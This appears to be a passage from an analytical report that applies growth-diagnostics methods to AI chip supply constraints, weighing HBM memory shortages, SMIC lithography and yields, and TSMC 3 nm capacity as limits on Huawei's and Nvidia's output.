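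With an elasticity of exactly zero and no slack, the rule fails even for small losses, because 1 percent less of the input means 1 percent less output whatever its share of spending. The rule also assumes that companies can buy as much as they like at the going price. If they cannot, spending understates the input's value. The HBM stack mentioned earlier costs $500 but adds $3,000 to a producer's earnings, six times as much. In the model of *Cascading Failures in Production Networks*, firms can go out of business and cause their suppliers and customers to fail too, and an industry's sales are a poor measure of how much the rest of the economy depends on it.

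A rise in an input's share of spending is still a useful warning that it may be binding, as long as chips use the same amount of each input as before. Newer chips use more memory, so its price per gigabyte is a better figure to watch than its share of spending.

### Objections to the method

Prices may not show scarcity. Chip designers buy much of their HBM and packaging under long contracts, and a price agreed a year ago may have little to do with today's shortage. Suppliers may also ration their customers instead of charging more, to keep good relations with them. But rationing can be detected from longer delivery times, deposits, and high prices on whatever small market remains open. Hausmann and colleagues could see that foreign lenders were rationing Brazil because the country had exhausted its borrowing capacity and its growth rose and fell with its access to foreign money. The claim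 that HBM is the constraint would be weakened if customers turned down stacks they had reserved, or if spot prices fell below contract prices, while demand for AI chips stayed strong.

Prices and sales are harder to interpret when the state backs the buyers, especially in China. A factory with government money may pay prices that no commercial return would justify, and a government can also hold purchases down. Slow sales of the H200 in China, for example, are weak evidence of how much Chinese companies wanted it. Analysts can rely more on physical evidence, such as idle machines, unused stocks and unfilled orders, which subsidies distort less. They can also compare inputs. A subsidy lets a factory pay more for everything, so it does not explain why the factory cannot get enough of one input while the others pile up. Partly idle advanced lines at SMIC or finished dies sitting in storage would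 be evidence against the claim that China is short of advanced logic.

Constraints also interact, so ranking them one at a time is risky. Lippolis reports that the economist Francisco Rodríguez asked why a government should remove one constraint completely when it could halve two, and that Hausmann's own country reports often recommend tackling several. In the four-input example, 50 percent more HBM adds 50,000 chips and 50 percent more packaging adds none, but both together add 100,000. When inputs must be combined in fixed proportions, as in this example, an analyst can calculate the effect of every combination. Otherwise, the combinations have to be tried in practice, and if more of one input changes nothing until a second input also grows, that is a sign that the first does not bind alone.

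A diagnosis can also go out of date because acting on it worked. The Dominican Republic grew fast for a decade after modest reforms, until its weak institutions, which had mattered less at first, contributed to a banking crisis in 2002. Lippolis doubts that any method can predict which constraint will come next. Prediction is somewhat easier for AI chips, because factories take years to build and companies announce many of them in advance.

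The most damaging criticism is that the method can justify any answer. On the Asian Development Bank's blog, Mercer-Blackman wrote that it seldom produces priorities in practice, because analysts can show that almost every problem is a major constraint in some context. In *Finance as the Binding Constraint to Growth*, Cheston, Cunningham and colleagues report from more than a decade of practice that a finance constraint is often harder to disprove than to prove. The same could easily happen with chips, because in a boom all the inputs are expensive and all the suppliers complain of shortages.

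The 2008 guide recommends using Bayes' theorem to weigh each symptom by how much more often it appears when an input binds than when it does not. Suppose an analyst gives each of four candidate inputs a 25 percent chance of binding. Prices rise 90 percent of the time for an input that binds, but in a boom they also rise 50 percent of the time for one that does not. A price rise then lifts the probability only to 0.225 ÷ (0.225 + 0.375), or 38 percent. A better symptom might be complete sets of all the other parts left unused because that input is missing. If this appears 90 percent of the time for a binding input and 10 percent of the time otherwise, seeing it raises the probability to 75 percent, and its absence lowers the probability to about 4 percent.

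The numbers here are invented, and Lippolis notes that economists rarely calculate such probabilities in growth diagnostics. They would need a record of past shortages to estimate real ones. In 2007 Avinash Dixit proposed a similar method for growth diagnostics, using a table of causes, their prior probabilities and their effects. Analysts without such a table can still apply the same tests to every input, not just the one they suspect. Santos and Hani likewise hold that nobody can judge one factor in isolation. Analysts can also say in advance which result would count against their suspicion. Anyone who believes that HBM limits Huawei's output, for instance, should expect more chips within a few months of a large new supply of usable stacks. If the stacks arrive and output stays flat, HBM was not the only constraint, and may not have been one at all.

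## Memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) has been scarce worldwide since 2025. It is even scarcer in China, where US export controls block legal imports, and costs several times as much there. Epoch AI says HBM is the binding constraint on Huawei's output. The evidence is strong for chips that use HBM but weaker for Huawei's total chip output.

### How HBM is made

HBM is made from DRAM, the ordinary working memory in phones and servers. The manufacturer etches thousands of vertical holes through each memory die and fills them with copper to form connections called through-silicon vias. It then grinds the wafers to a few tens of microns, cuts out the dies and stacks eight, twelve or sixteen of them on a base die that exchanges data with the processor. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, puts 3,000 vias in each layer of its eight-layer stacks, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *2026 végén indul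 a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026).

One bad layer can ruin the whole stack, so small failure rates compound. If each layer joined correctly 99 percent of the time, 92 percent of eight-layer stacks and 85 percent of sixteen-layer stacks would work. At 95 percent, the figures would be 66 and 44 percent.

CXMT also loses many dies before it stacks them. HardverFokusz.hu puts its yield at about 30 percent in wafer production and 70 percent in stacking, for a combined yield of about 21 percent. Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reports an overall yield of 20 to 30 percent for HBM3E, the generation that most AI chips now use, compared with around 70 percent at SK Hynix.

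*The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) estimates that HBM also uses about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM. The vias and the wide connection to the processor take up silicon that could have held memory cells, and a failed stack wastes good dies along with the bad one. The ratio could approach four with HBM4, which is now replacing HBM3E, and go higher with the generation after that. Without new factories, a memory maker therefore has to give up about three bits of ordinary memory for each extra bit of HBM.

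### The worldwide shortage

Epoch AI estimates that by the second half of 2025, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon were buying nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Nvidia's share rose from roughly 45 percent in early 2024 to over 75 percent. The American companies had moved to chips that carry more memory, and export controls had cut off China, previously a major buyer. In December 2024, Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks to Chinese customers, worth about $1.4 billion, or $200 each.

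All three big suppliers have since effectively sold out. The market research firm TrendForce expects the shortage to last through 2027, as 박 (2026) reports in *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다…GPU 업계 '12단→8단' 검토*. Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, expects supply to stay tight beyond 2027. New supply depends on new factories, which need construction time, skilled workers and energy infrastructure, according to 观察者网's *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价，部分产品两个月内涨幅达到20%至50%*. Samsung has committed about 70 percent of its memory capacity through 2031 to long-term customers such as Nvidia, Microsoft and Google, according to 东方财富网's *存储缺货难解 三星70%产能锁定到2031年 HBM现货价已涨至合约价四倍* (2026).

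Because HBM sells under annual contracts, its price understates how scarce it is. HBM3E was still selling for about $1.50 per gigabit (an eighth of a gigabyte) in October 2026, according to 董 in *三星HBM4报价为HBM3E三倍，押注AI算力军备竞赛重塑定价权*. Ordinary DRAM prices had soared by then. A wafer holds about three times as many bits of ordinary DRAM as of HBM, so it earns more revenue as ordinary DRAM once that sells for more than a third of the HBM price, here about $0.50 per gigabit.

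Chiam and colleagues found in March 2026 that profit margins on ordinary DRAM were close to or above those on contracted HBM. Memory makers therefore had little reason to switch more wafers to HBM at the contract price. A customer who wanted extra stacks would have had to pay at least what the wafers could earn elsewhere, and that amount is a better guide than the contract price to the value of one more stack.

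HBM contract prices for 2027 are starting to catch up. 董 reports that Samsung has asked for $4 to $5 per gigabit for HBM4, and TrendForce expects the average HBM price to rise by 121 percent. Some of the increase pays for faster memory, but Li (2026), in *SK Hynix's HBM paradox*, also links SK Hynix's power to raise HBM4 prices to the surge in ordinary memory.

Weaker sales of phones and PCs would free only limited capacity for HBM. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25 percent cut in consumer shipments would free memory equal to nearly 80 percent of this year's HBM demand. If that compares bits with bits, the freed wafers could meet only about a quarter of this year's HBM demand, because each bit of HBM uses three times as much wafer capacity as a bit of consumer memory. Their central forecast is a cut of 10 to 15 percent.

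Chip designers are therefore looking for ways to use less HBM. The same number of memory dies makes 50 percent more eight-layer stacks than twelve-layer ones, although TrendForce expects each gigabyte to cost 10 to 20 percent more. People in the industry told the investment bank Cantor that Nvidia wanted the shorter stacks so that it could still ship about 15 million GPUs, according to 박 (2026), in *HBM4 헐값이라더니”…美 IB가 본 SK하이닉스 가격은 달랐다*. Some investors instead took Nvidia's interest as a sign of weak demand. The higher cost per gigabyte supports Cantor's account, since a company with plenty of memory would have less reason to pay it.

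HBM may still not be the main limit on the US-led supply chain. In March, Chiam and colleagues treated TSMC's 3 nm logic as the tighter constraint and memory as the next one.

### The argument about China

The argument that HBM limits Huawei's output has six premises:

1. Ascend chips with HBM need a fixed number of stacks: eight for a 910C and four for a 950DT.
2. Chinese companies have not been able to buy these stacks legally since the controls took effect.
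3. The stockpile they built up beforehand runs out in 2026.
4. Chinese factories make too few stacks to replace it.
5. Smugglers bring in too few to fill the gap.
6. Huawei has enough logic dies, packaging capacity and customers to make more chips than its memory allows.

The recipe and the ban are well documented. The stockpile is an estimate, but two sources agree on its size. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) counts 6 million Samsung stacks bought by Chinese companies before the US announced its controls and another 7 million in the month before they took effect. Epoch AI also starts from about 13 million stacks, of 16 gigabytes each, and assumes that 80 percent went to Huawei and that 80 percent of packages work:

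13 million × 16 GB × 0.8 × 0.8 = 133 million GB

By the end of 2025, Huawei had used about 97 million GB of the stockpiled memory in some 300,000 Ascend 910B chips and 610,000 910Cs. The remaining 36 million GB would be enough for about 280,000 more 910Cs. Memory smuggled in 2025 saved enough of the stockpile for another 150,000. None of the stockpiled memory suits the newer 950DT, which needs faster and larger stacks.

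The result is Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026. The H100e column here counts each Ascend 950 as about 0.5 H100e and each 910C as 0.76.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100e | Bandwidth per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 | 1.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled or earlier smuggled HBM | 430,000 | 330,000 | 3.2 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | Domestic HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 | 4 TB/s |
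| Ascend 950DT | Newly smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 | 4 TB/s |

Huawei's chips add up to 1.5 million and their compute to about 870,000 H100e, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. Epoch AI's own total for Huawei is close, at 880,000. Chips with Chinese HBM provide only about a seventh of Huawei's compute, while those with foreign HBM provide more than 40 percent.

Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75 percent of CXMT's HBM. It also assumes that XMC, a smaller Chinese memory maker, produces a tenth as much as CXMT and sells it all to Huawei. The figure for new smuggling is the least certain in the table. Epoch AI inferred it from unexplained revenue at two memory distributors and calls it highly speculative.

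The premise that Huawei has spare logic and packaging is harder to check. Epoch AI assumes it in its projections and acknowledges that its figures for output from domestic HBM would be upper bounds if logic or packaging ran out first. The best evidence comes from the design of the 950PR and from what Huawei has asked of its customers.

### The Ascend 950PR

Huawei began mass production of the 950PR in early 2026 and planned the 950DT, the version with HBM, for the fourth quarter. Huawei describes the 950PR's memory, HiBL 1.0, as its own form of HBM, but Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, the low-power memory used in phones and laptops. In a purported photograph of the chip, the memory modules sit too far from the logic dies to be HBM. CXMT was also making plenty of LPDDR at the start of 2026 but could make very little HBM.

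The 950PR has as much memory as the 910C but half the memory bandwidth. Huawei therefore sells it for prefill, which depends less on bandwidth, and reserves the scarcer HBM for the 950DT, which handles decode.

The 950PR appeared before the 950DT, which is evidence that memory was holding back the 950DT. Huawei had logic dies for hundreds of thousands of 950PRs months before it could pair the same dies with HBM. But slower memory does not by itself prove a shortage. Nvidia gets more HBM than anyone else, yet it also sells the RTX Pro 6000, which uses ordinary graphics memory and has almost the same speed and bandwidth as the 950PR.

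The 950PR is also a problem for the argument that HBM limits Huawei's total output. The chip needs no HBM, so a company with spare logic dies and packaging could make more 950PRs. Something else must have kept the number to about 750,000. It could be the supply of logic dies or LPDDR, or a lack of buyers for a chip with slow memory. A lack of buyers is the least likely, because the 950PR's price has risen by about a third this year.

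If logic dies are the limit, extra HBM would not let Huawei make more chips. Huawei would instead make more 950DTs and fewer 950PRs, and the 950DT has more memory bandwidth but no more compute. HBM would then limit how much bandwidth Huawei can sell, and logic would limit how many Ascend 950s it can make. This matters because the 950PR accounts for half of Huawei's chips in 2026 but only about 31 percent of their combined memory bandwidth.

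### Prices inside and outside China

A broker in Shenzhen told the technology news site The Information that an HBM3E unit now costs about $4,000 in China, up from several hundred dollars a year ago. Stan (2026), in *HBM smuggling*, relays the report and TechRadar's objection that it relies heavily on anonymous dealers and gives no shipment volumes. Reuters' *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) supports the general picture. Its sources, also anonymous, say that HBM on China's grey market typically costs several times what buyers elsewhere pay.

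Foreign prices show how much of this comes from the worldwide shortage. The broker did not give the unit's size, so the table covers the two common sizes of HBM3E stack. It uses the contract price of $1.50 per gigabit and 东方财富网's report that spot prices, for immediate delivery, had reached four times contract prices by September.

| Price of one HBM3E stack | 24 GB | 36 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign contract price | $288 | $432 |
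| Foreign spot price | $1,150 | $1,730 |
| Reported price in China | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Chinese price ÷ foreign spot price | 3.5 | 2.3 |

HBM sells in China for about nine to fourteen times the foreign contract price. The worldwide shortage raises the price by a factor of about four, and conditions specific to China raise it by a further factor of two to three and a half. The China-specific increase includes the smugglers' costs and profits as well as the effect of the controls. This split is rough because the spot market for HBM is small.

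A year ago, the Chinese price of several hundred dollars was close to the foreign contract price, even though the controls had been in force for most of 2025. Chinese chipmakers still had their stockpile, and more memory was available elsewhere. The controls only became expensive for China once the stockpile was running down and memory was scarce elsewhere too. If the United States lifted them now, Chinese companies would still be bidding for memory that suppliers had mostly promised to others.

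At the new prices, it would be hard for Huawei to smuggle enough HBM to end its shortage. Epoch AI considered a 2028 scenario in which Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied to it. Huawei's output would reach about 11 percent of Nvidia's, and the memory would cost more than $40 billion at $15 per gigabyte. At $4,000 a stack, the same amount would cost about $300 billion or more. The estimate of 80,000 chips from newly smuggled HBM in 2026 may also be too high, because Epoch AI assumed a price of $15 per gigabyte when converting distributors' revenue into stacks. If distributors charged more, they sold fewer stacks for the same revenue.

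Ascend prices have risen too, though by much less. Reuters reports that in September Huawei raised the indicated price of the 950DT to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), 20 to 50 percent more than it had quoted two months earlier. Cambricon raised the price of its next chip by 20 to 30 percent. Four memory stacks at $4,000 each would make up over 40 percent of the price of a 950DT, so more expensive memory could explain the whole increase if Huawei had to buy it on the grey market. Epoch AI had assumed a price of about $20,000, at which the 950DT would match Nvidia's B300 in memory bandwidth per dollar. At $37,000, it offers about half the B300's bandwidth per dollar.

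The prices of older models fit an HBM shortage less neatly. The 910C, which uses eight HBM stacks, rose by about a fifth, from about 90,000 yuan in January to more than 110,000. The 950PR rose by about a third, from roughly 60,000 to more than 80,000 yuan, although it probably contains no HBM. Its memory has also become more expensive. China Daily's *Phone prices jump amid AI chip supply squeeze* (2026) reports that memory costs have risen five- to sevenfold since early 2025. Chinese companies are also short of AI chips of every kind. Ascend prices are therefore good evidence that compute is scarce in China, but they do not show that HBM is the cause.

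### The other three tests

HBM passes the price test, but there is little evidence yet on whether chip output rises with HBM supply. Reuters reports that Chinese chipmakers have struggled to get enough advanced memory to raise output, but nobody has published production figures to compare with memory deliveries. Shipments to a single customer can rise without a matching rise in output. The chip designer Iluvatar CoreX doubled its planned deliveries to ByteDance to 100,000 chips this year, partly by handing over chips it had meant to use itself.

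Workarounds provide stronger evidence of an HBM shortage. Stan reports that Huawei has asked some customers to find their own HBM and has told some that its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory. Huawei could use customers' HBM only if it had logic dies to pair with it and a packaging line to join them. The request therefore suggests that Huawei has some of both to spare, at least for its high-bandwidth chips, though it could also be shifting the cost and legal risk of buying smuggled memory to its customers. CXMT's costly decision to start production with as few as one usable chip in five also makes sense mainly if HBM is very scarce.

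The last test is whether designs that need little of the input do relatively well. Huawei makes more 950PRs than any other Ascend chip, as we would expect if memory were the binding constraint. But the 950PR reached the market first and does a different job from the 950DT, so its success may also have other causes.

### Chinese HBM production

CXMT was the fourth-largest DRAM supplier in the second quarter of 2026, with 10 percent of worldwide revenue, but it is new to HBM. In February, AI Frontiers said it was making second-generation HBM, comparable to what South Korean companies first produced in 2016. By August it had begun making HBM3E in small quantities, according to The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. By late October it had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and expected to begin limited production within two months, Reuters reports.

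The samples performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3 than its HBM3E. That may be good enough for Huawei, since Epoch AI expects the 950DT to need roughly HBM3-class memory. Quantity is the larger problem. *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) reported on 25 November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume.

Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 chips with domestic HBM in 2026 now looks high. It assumes five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing the AI chip, so wafers that CXMT starts in November or December would not become chips until spring 2027. Without those 240,000 chips, Huawei's 2026 total would fall to about 1.26 million chips, equivalent to about 760,000 H100s.

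AI Frontiers is more optimistic about Chinese factories. Its best guess in February was that they could make about 7 million units of HBM in 2026, enough for roughly 600,000 chips with performance similar to the H100:

7 million stacks ÷ 8 per chip × 0.7 packaging yield = 612,500 chips

That figure covers all Chinese chip designers, while Epoch AI's covers only Huawei. It also came before reports of CXMT's low yields and late start, and AI Frontiers called its estimates highly uncertain. Even if it were right, 600,000 H100-class chips would be less than 3 percent of Nvidia's output this year. But if Huawei got most of the memory, there would be more than twice as many Ascend chips with domestic HBM as Epoch AI counts.

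Huawei's own HBM designs could also weaken the argument. Huawei says the 950DT uses a proprietary memory called HiZQ 2.0, with 144 gigabytes and 4 terabytes per second of bandwidth, but has not said who makes it. AI Frontiers suggests that the maker is CXMT, or Huawei with partners. If CXMT makes it, the design adds nothing to the supply in Epoch AI's estimate, which already counts those wafers. If Huawei has a separate factory making HBM, domestic supply is larger than outsiders think. However, Huawei has asked customers to find their own memory, which suggests that any such factory is still small.

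CXMT's output could grow quickly, which is partly why Epoch AI expects memory to matter less by 2028. SemiAnalysis, in figures that Epoch AI uses, expects CXMT to devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026 and 3.3 times as many, 100,000, by the end of 2028. Raising the yield from 20 percent to SK Hynix's 70 percent would multiply output by another 3.5. CXMT has probably bought enough equipment to make HBM through 2026 or 2027, according to an analysis that AI Frontiers cites, but may then struggle to expand. Ordinary DRAM is also so profitable now that CXMT gives up a lot of money on every wafer it moves to HBM.

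CXMT will probably make its first large deliveries of HBM3E in 2027, which will show whether extra memory raises Huawei's output. If production of the 950PR then falls by about as much as production of the 950DT rises, the limit is more likely to be the supply of the logic dies that both chips use.

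## Lithography and the supply of logic wafers

Huawei's supply of logic dies depends on how many wafers SMIC can process and how many working dies it gets from each one. Lithography, the step that prints circuit patterns with light, affects both. SMIC uses older lithography machines than TSMC does.

### Printing with DUV and EUV

A lithography machine, or scanner, shines light through a mask that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip. The light falls on a wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical. Other machines then etch the pattern into the wafer or fill it with metal, and the cycle repeats for the next layer. SMIC's 7 nm process has more than 60 such layers, about 40 of them critical, according to *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* (Patel, Ahmad and Xie, 2023).

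The finest pattern that a scanner can print in one exposure depends mainly on the wavelength of its light:

half-pitch = k1 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The half-pitch is half the distance between neighbouring lines. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect, and k1 covers the rest of the process. In volume production k1 seldom goes much below 0.3. At that value, the best deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners, with 193 nm light and an aperture of 1.35, can print a half-pitch of about 43 nm. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners, with 13.5 nm light and an aperture of 0.33, can print about 12 nm. The finest wires in a 7 nm chip have a half-pitch of roughly 20 nm, so an EUV scanner can print them in one exposure and a DUV scanner cannot.

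Chipmakers without EUV use multipatterning. They split a dense pattern between two or more masks and print the parts in turn. They can also print widely spaced lines, coat their sides with a thin film, remove the lines and use the remaining film as a pattern twice as dense. Both methods add steps, and a misalignment of a few nanometres can ruin the layer.

Extra exposures also take up scanner time. Patel and colleagues heard in 2023 that SMIC's first 7 nm factory would have 15 advanced DUV scanners. ASML, the Dutch company that makes them, said its newest model could print 330 layers an hour. Patel and colleagues halved that to be cautious and assumed that all 60 layers needed these scanners:

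15 scanners × 165 layers an hour × 720 hours ÷ 60 layers = about 30,000 wafers a month

If a denser process needed 80 exposures per wafer, the same scanners could print only about 22,000 wafers a month. The effect on cost is smaller. Patel and colleagues estimated that making 5 nm chips without EUV would raise lithography costs by 55 to 60 percent. Lithography is about 30 percent of the cost of processing a wafer, so each wafer would cost a little under a fifth more, before counting any yield loss.

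### Why large dies fail more often

A simple model of yield assumes that defects land on the wafer at random and that one defect ruins a die:

yield = e^(−D × A)

Here D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI takes the Kirin 9020, a Huawei phone chip of 137 mm², and assumes that 70 percent of the dies work:

D = −ln(0.70) ÷ 1.37 = 0.26 defects per cm²
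yield of an 800 mm² die = e^(−0.26 × 8) = 12 percent

The table applies the same formula to Huawei's AI chips and also uses a lower defect density of 0.14, which Patel and colleagues heard from Chinese sources in 2023. TSMC's comparable processes had about half that density. The die counts exclude dies lost at the wafer's edge.

| Die | Area | Yield at 0.26 | Good dies per wafer | Yield at 0.14 | Good dies per wafer |
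|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 | 137 mm² | 70% | 320 | 83% | 380 |
| Ascend 950 (one of two) | 400 mm² | 35% | 50 | 57% | 82 |
| Ascend 910C (one of two) | 665 mm² | 18% | 14 | 39% | 32 |
| Largest AI dies | 800 mm² | 12% | 8 | 33% | 21 |

This explains why Huawei used smaller dies in the Ascend 950 than in the 910C. At 0.26 defects per square centimeter, a wafer gives either seven 910Cs, worth about 5 H100e, or 25 Ascend 950s, worth about 13 H100e. The 950's real advantage is probably smaller, because SMIC makes it on a newer process that is likely to have more defects. Designers can also sell some faulty dies with the bad sections switched off, which helps large dies most.

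### Too few wafers or weaker chips

Lithography can limit a country's compute by restricting how many wafers it can make or how many transistors fit on each wafer. Transistor density clearly limits China. SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits about 224 million, according to Epoch AI. SMIC's next process, N+4, should increase density by only 20 percent. TSMC will also improve, so Epoch AI expects it to keep a roughly twofold lead through 2030.

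Weak logic also makes the memory shortage worse, because each scarce HBM stack then supports less compute.

It is harder to tell whether China also has too few wafers. SemiAnalysis gave what it called a conservative estimate of SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below: 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 includes about 1.07 million Ascend 950s, which need 2.14 million dies, or about 2.7 million if a fifth of packages fail. At 50 good dies per wafer, Huawei would need about 4,500 wafers a month, or 7 percent of SMIC's estimated 2026 capacity.

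The slack may be smaller than it looks, because SMIC's total includes its older N+2 process as well as N+3, which it uses for the 950. SMIC does not publish separate figures. If it could make only 10,000 N+3 wafers a month, a yield of about 16 percent would give Huawei just enough dies. That yield corresponds to 0.46 defects per square centimetre, which is quite possible on a new process. A shortage of N+3 dies could therefore have limited the 950PR to about 750,000 chips this year.

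Evidence on N+3 yields is thin. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026), based on a teardown of the Kirin 9030 phone chip, judged N+3 unsuitable for data centre chips because large dies would yield poorly. Two months later, the firm's *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) described a possible workaround using smaller dies, advanced packaging and twice as many wafers. Huawei has already adopted the first two. The journal American Affairs reports low and inconsistent yields at SMIC, which has been under pressure to push ASML's DUV machines beyond their intended use.

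Cambricon's plan to sell 500,000 AI chips in 2026 will test SMIC's older N+2 process. Tom's Hardware notes that reaching that number would show that SMIC can make far more AI silicon than most observers assumed. A shortfall would be harder to interpret, because a lack of memory could also cause it.

China's requests in trade talks suggest that memory was a tighter limit than logic dies in 2025. Chinese officials asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM but did not ask for lithography tools or access to TSMC, according to SemiAnalysis. This is only moderate evidence, because negotiators may ask for what they think they can get. SemiAnalysis also expected SMIC to make enough dies that year for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, more chips than Huawei had enough HBM to finish.

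### The 2023 phone chip and the TSMC dies

For years, the US government treated lithography as the decisive input. From 2018 it pressed the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling EUV machines to China, according to TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*. US export controls in 2022 also targeted China's advanced logic factories. Then in 2023, Huawei released a phone with the Kirin 9000S, a 7 nm chip that SMIC had made without EUV.

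Patel and colleagues compared processor cores of the same design in the Kirin and in a 2022 Qualcomm chip that Samsung had made on a nominally newer process, and found that speed and power use were about the same. They concluded that the sanctions had failed.

The chip proved that SMIC could make working 7 nm chips with DUV. This should not have been a great surprise, because TSMC had used the same ASML model to bring its own 7 nm process up to more than 100,000 wafers a month. But a phone chip is weak evidence about AI chips, because a process that yields 70 percent on the phone die may yield 12 percent on the largest AI dies. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to be able to make large single dies for AI within about two years. Huawei instead relied heavily on TSMC dies for the 910C and then shrank its dies for the 950. Patel and colleagues were closer when they predicted a 5 nm-class chip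 in 2025 or 2026. The Kirin 9030 roughly fits that prediction, although N+3 is less dense than the 130 million transistors per square millimetre they thought possible.

Huawei got the TSMC dies by evading the export controls. In 2024 it bought about $500 million of 7 nm wafers through the Chinese chip designer Sophgo, according to Epoch AI. If those wafers supplied all of the 2.9 million dies in Huawei's stockpile, each die cost about $170, while an HBM3E stack now reportedly costs $4,000 in China.

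Huawei's purchase of TSMC dies is good evidence that SMIC could not make enough Ascend dies in 2024. SemiAnalysis thinks Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 would have been much lower without the TSMC dies. Lithography may therefore have limited the number of Chinese chips until those dies arrived and hid the shortage. Huawei's output in those years is a poor measure of SMIC's capacity, and the purchase does not show that SMIC is still short of capacity. SemiAnalysis expected the stockpile to run out by about the middle of 2026, so Huawei's output in 2027 will be a much better measure.

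TSMC's production for Chinese companies may still be freeing SMIC capacity for AI dies. SemiAnalysis believes that Huawei has used shell companies to have TSMC make networking chips and data centre processors, and Xiaomi and Oppo can legally order phone chips from TSMC.

### Equipment behind the memory shortage

Memory factories also need lithography, etching and deposition machines. The leading memory makers use EUV for the finest layers of their newest DRAM, but CXMT has to work without it. CEIAS attributes China's problems in both logic and memory to its limited access to EUV and the better DUV machines. HBM can therefore be the binding constraint on this year's chips while the supply of equipment limits how fast HBM production can grow.

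Lithography is probably not the main equipment problem for HBM, however. CXMT can process more than 250,000 DRAM wafers a month, and only about a tenth of them are likely to go to HBM by the end of 2026. CXMT already prints far more memory than it can turn into stacks. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis reported that CXMT had not yet installed the tools needed to convert ordinary DRAM lines to HBM. The most important of these tools make through-silicon vias.

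CXMT has stockpiled tools and can still buy leading via-making equipment from Japanese suppliers. Japan and the Netherlands often match new American controls about six months late, or not at all, which gives Chinese factories time to place large orders. The controls cover the leading machines for bonding HBM layers, but SemiAnalysis thinks older bonders can do the work more slowly at little extra cost. A ban on one kind of tool may therefore only slow CXMT down, though a ban on via-making tools would probably do more damage if Japan joined it.

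### China's own EUV machine

China cannot buy EUV lithography machines, so it is trying to build one. According to Reuters' sources, as summarised by TrendForce (2025), engineers in Shenzhen completed a prototype in early 2025 that generates EUV light but had not produced a working chip by December. The government wants working chips by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

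Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and guide the light with mirrors instead of lenses. TechRepublic's *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’* reports that only the German company Zeiss can make mirrors precise enough, and that the Chinese team is struggling to copy them. The team also takes parts from older machines and buys others through middlemen, which may be enough for one prototype but not for a fleet of scanners. heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system* reports that former ASML employees have been essential to the project. One of them, Lin Nan, used to run ASML's work on light sources.

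A first chip from a Chinese EUV machine in 2030 would not mean large numbers of AI chips that year. According to the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC needs more than five years to develop a new process and bring it to high volume, even though it can buy finished EUV machines. SMIC could do some of this work while the Chinese machine is still in development, but it would be surprising if Chinese EUV machines made many AI chips before the early 2030s.

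### TSMC's 3 nm shortage

The US-led supply chain is short of logic wafers for a different reason, which is that TSMC lacks cleanroom space. TSMC orders its machines well ahead, and in July it told investors that it foresaw no bottlenecks in its expansion plans. But it has to finish a building before it can install machines, and Chiam and colleagues expected in March that it would be unable to meet demand for two years.

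The shortage is worst at 3 nm because almost all the main AI chips are moving to that process at once. Nvidia's Rubin, Google's newest TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3 all use it, as do many of the processors and networking chips around them. Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI will take just under 60 percent of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027. They expected TSMC to run its 3 nm lines beyond their rated capacity in the second half of this year.

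According to TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (2026), TSMC had raised 3 nm capacity to between 160,000 and 175,000 wafers a month by the second quarter and still could not fill its orders. In June TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told reporters that the company was "trying not to become the bottleneck" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that the shortage had not eased by September.

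TSMC does not usually add capacity to a process once it has reached its target, TrendForce notes, but it is making an exception for 3 nm. It is converting 5 nm machines to 3 nm, which supplies some wafers sooner than new factories can. A factory in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, should start volume production in the first half of 2027, and one in Japan in 2028. TSMC has also brought its second Arizona factory forward to the third quarter of 2027 and added another in Tainan for the first half of 2028, according to 张 in *台积电法说会*. A wafer takes about half a year to become a running chip, so even the first of these factories will add little compute before late 2027.

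Until then, AI companies can get more 3 nm wafers mainly by taking them from other buyers. Phone makers are the most likely source, because rising memory prices are making phones more expensive and reducing sales. Chiam and colleagues calculate that moving 5 percent of this year's 437,000 phone wafers to AI would make about 100,000 more Rubin GPUs. Moving 25 percent would make about 700,000, equal to 12 percent of the chips Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce this year.

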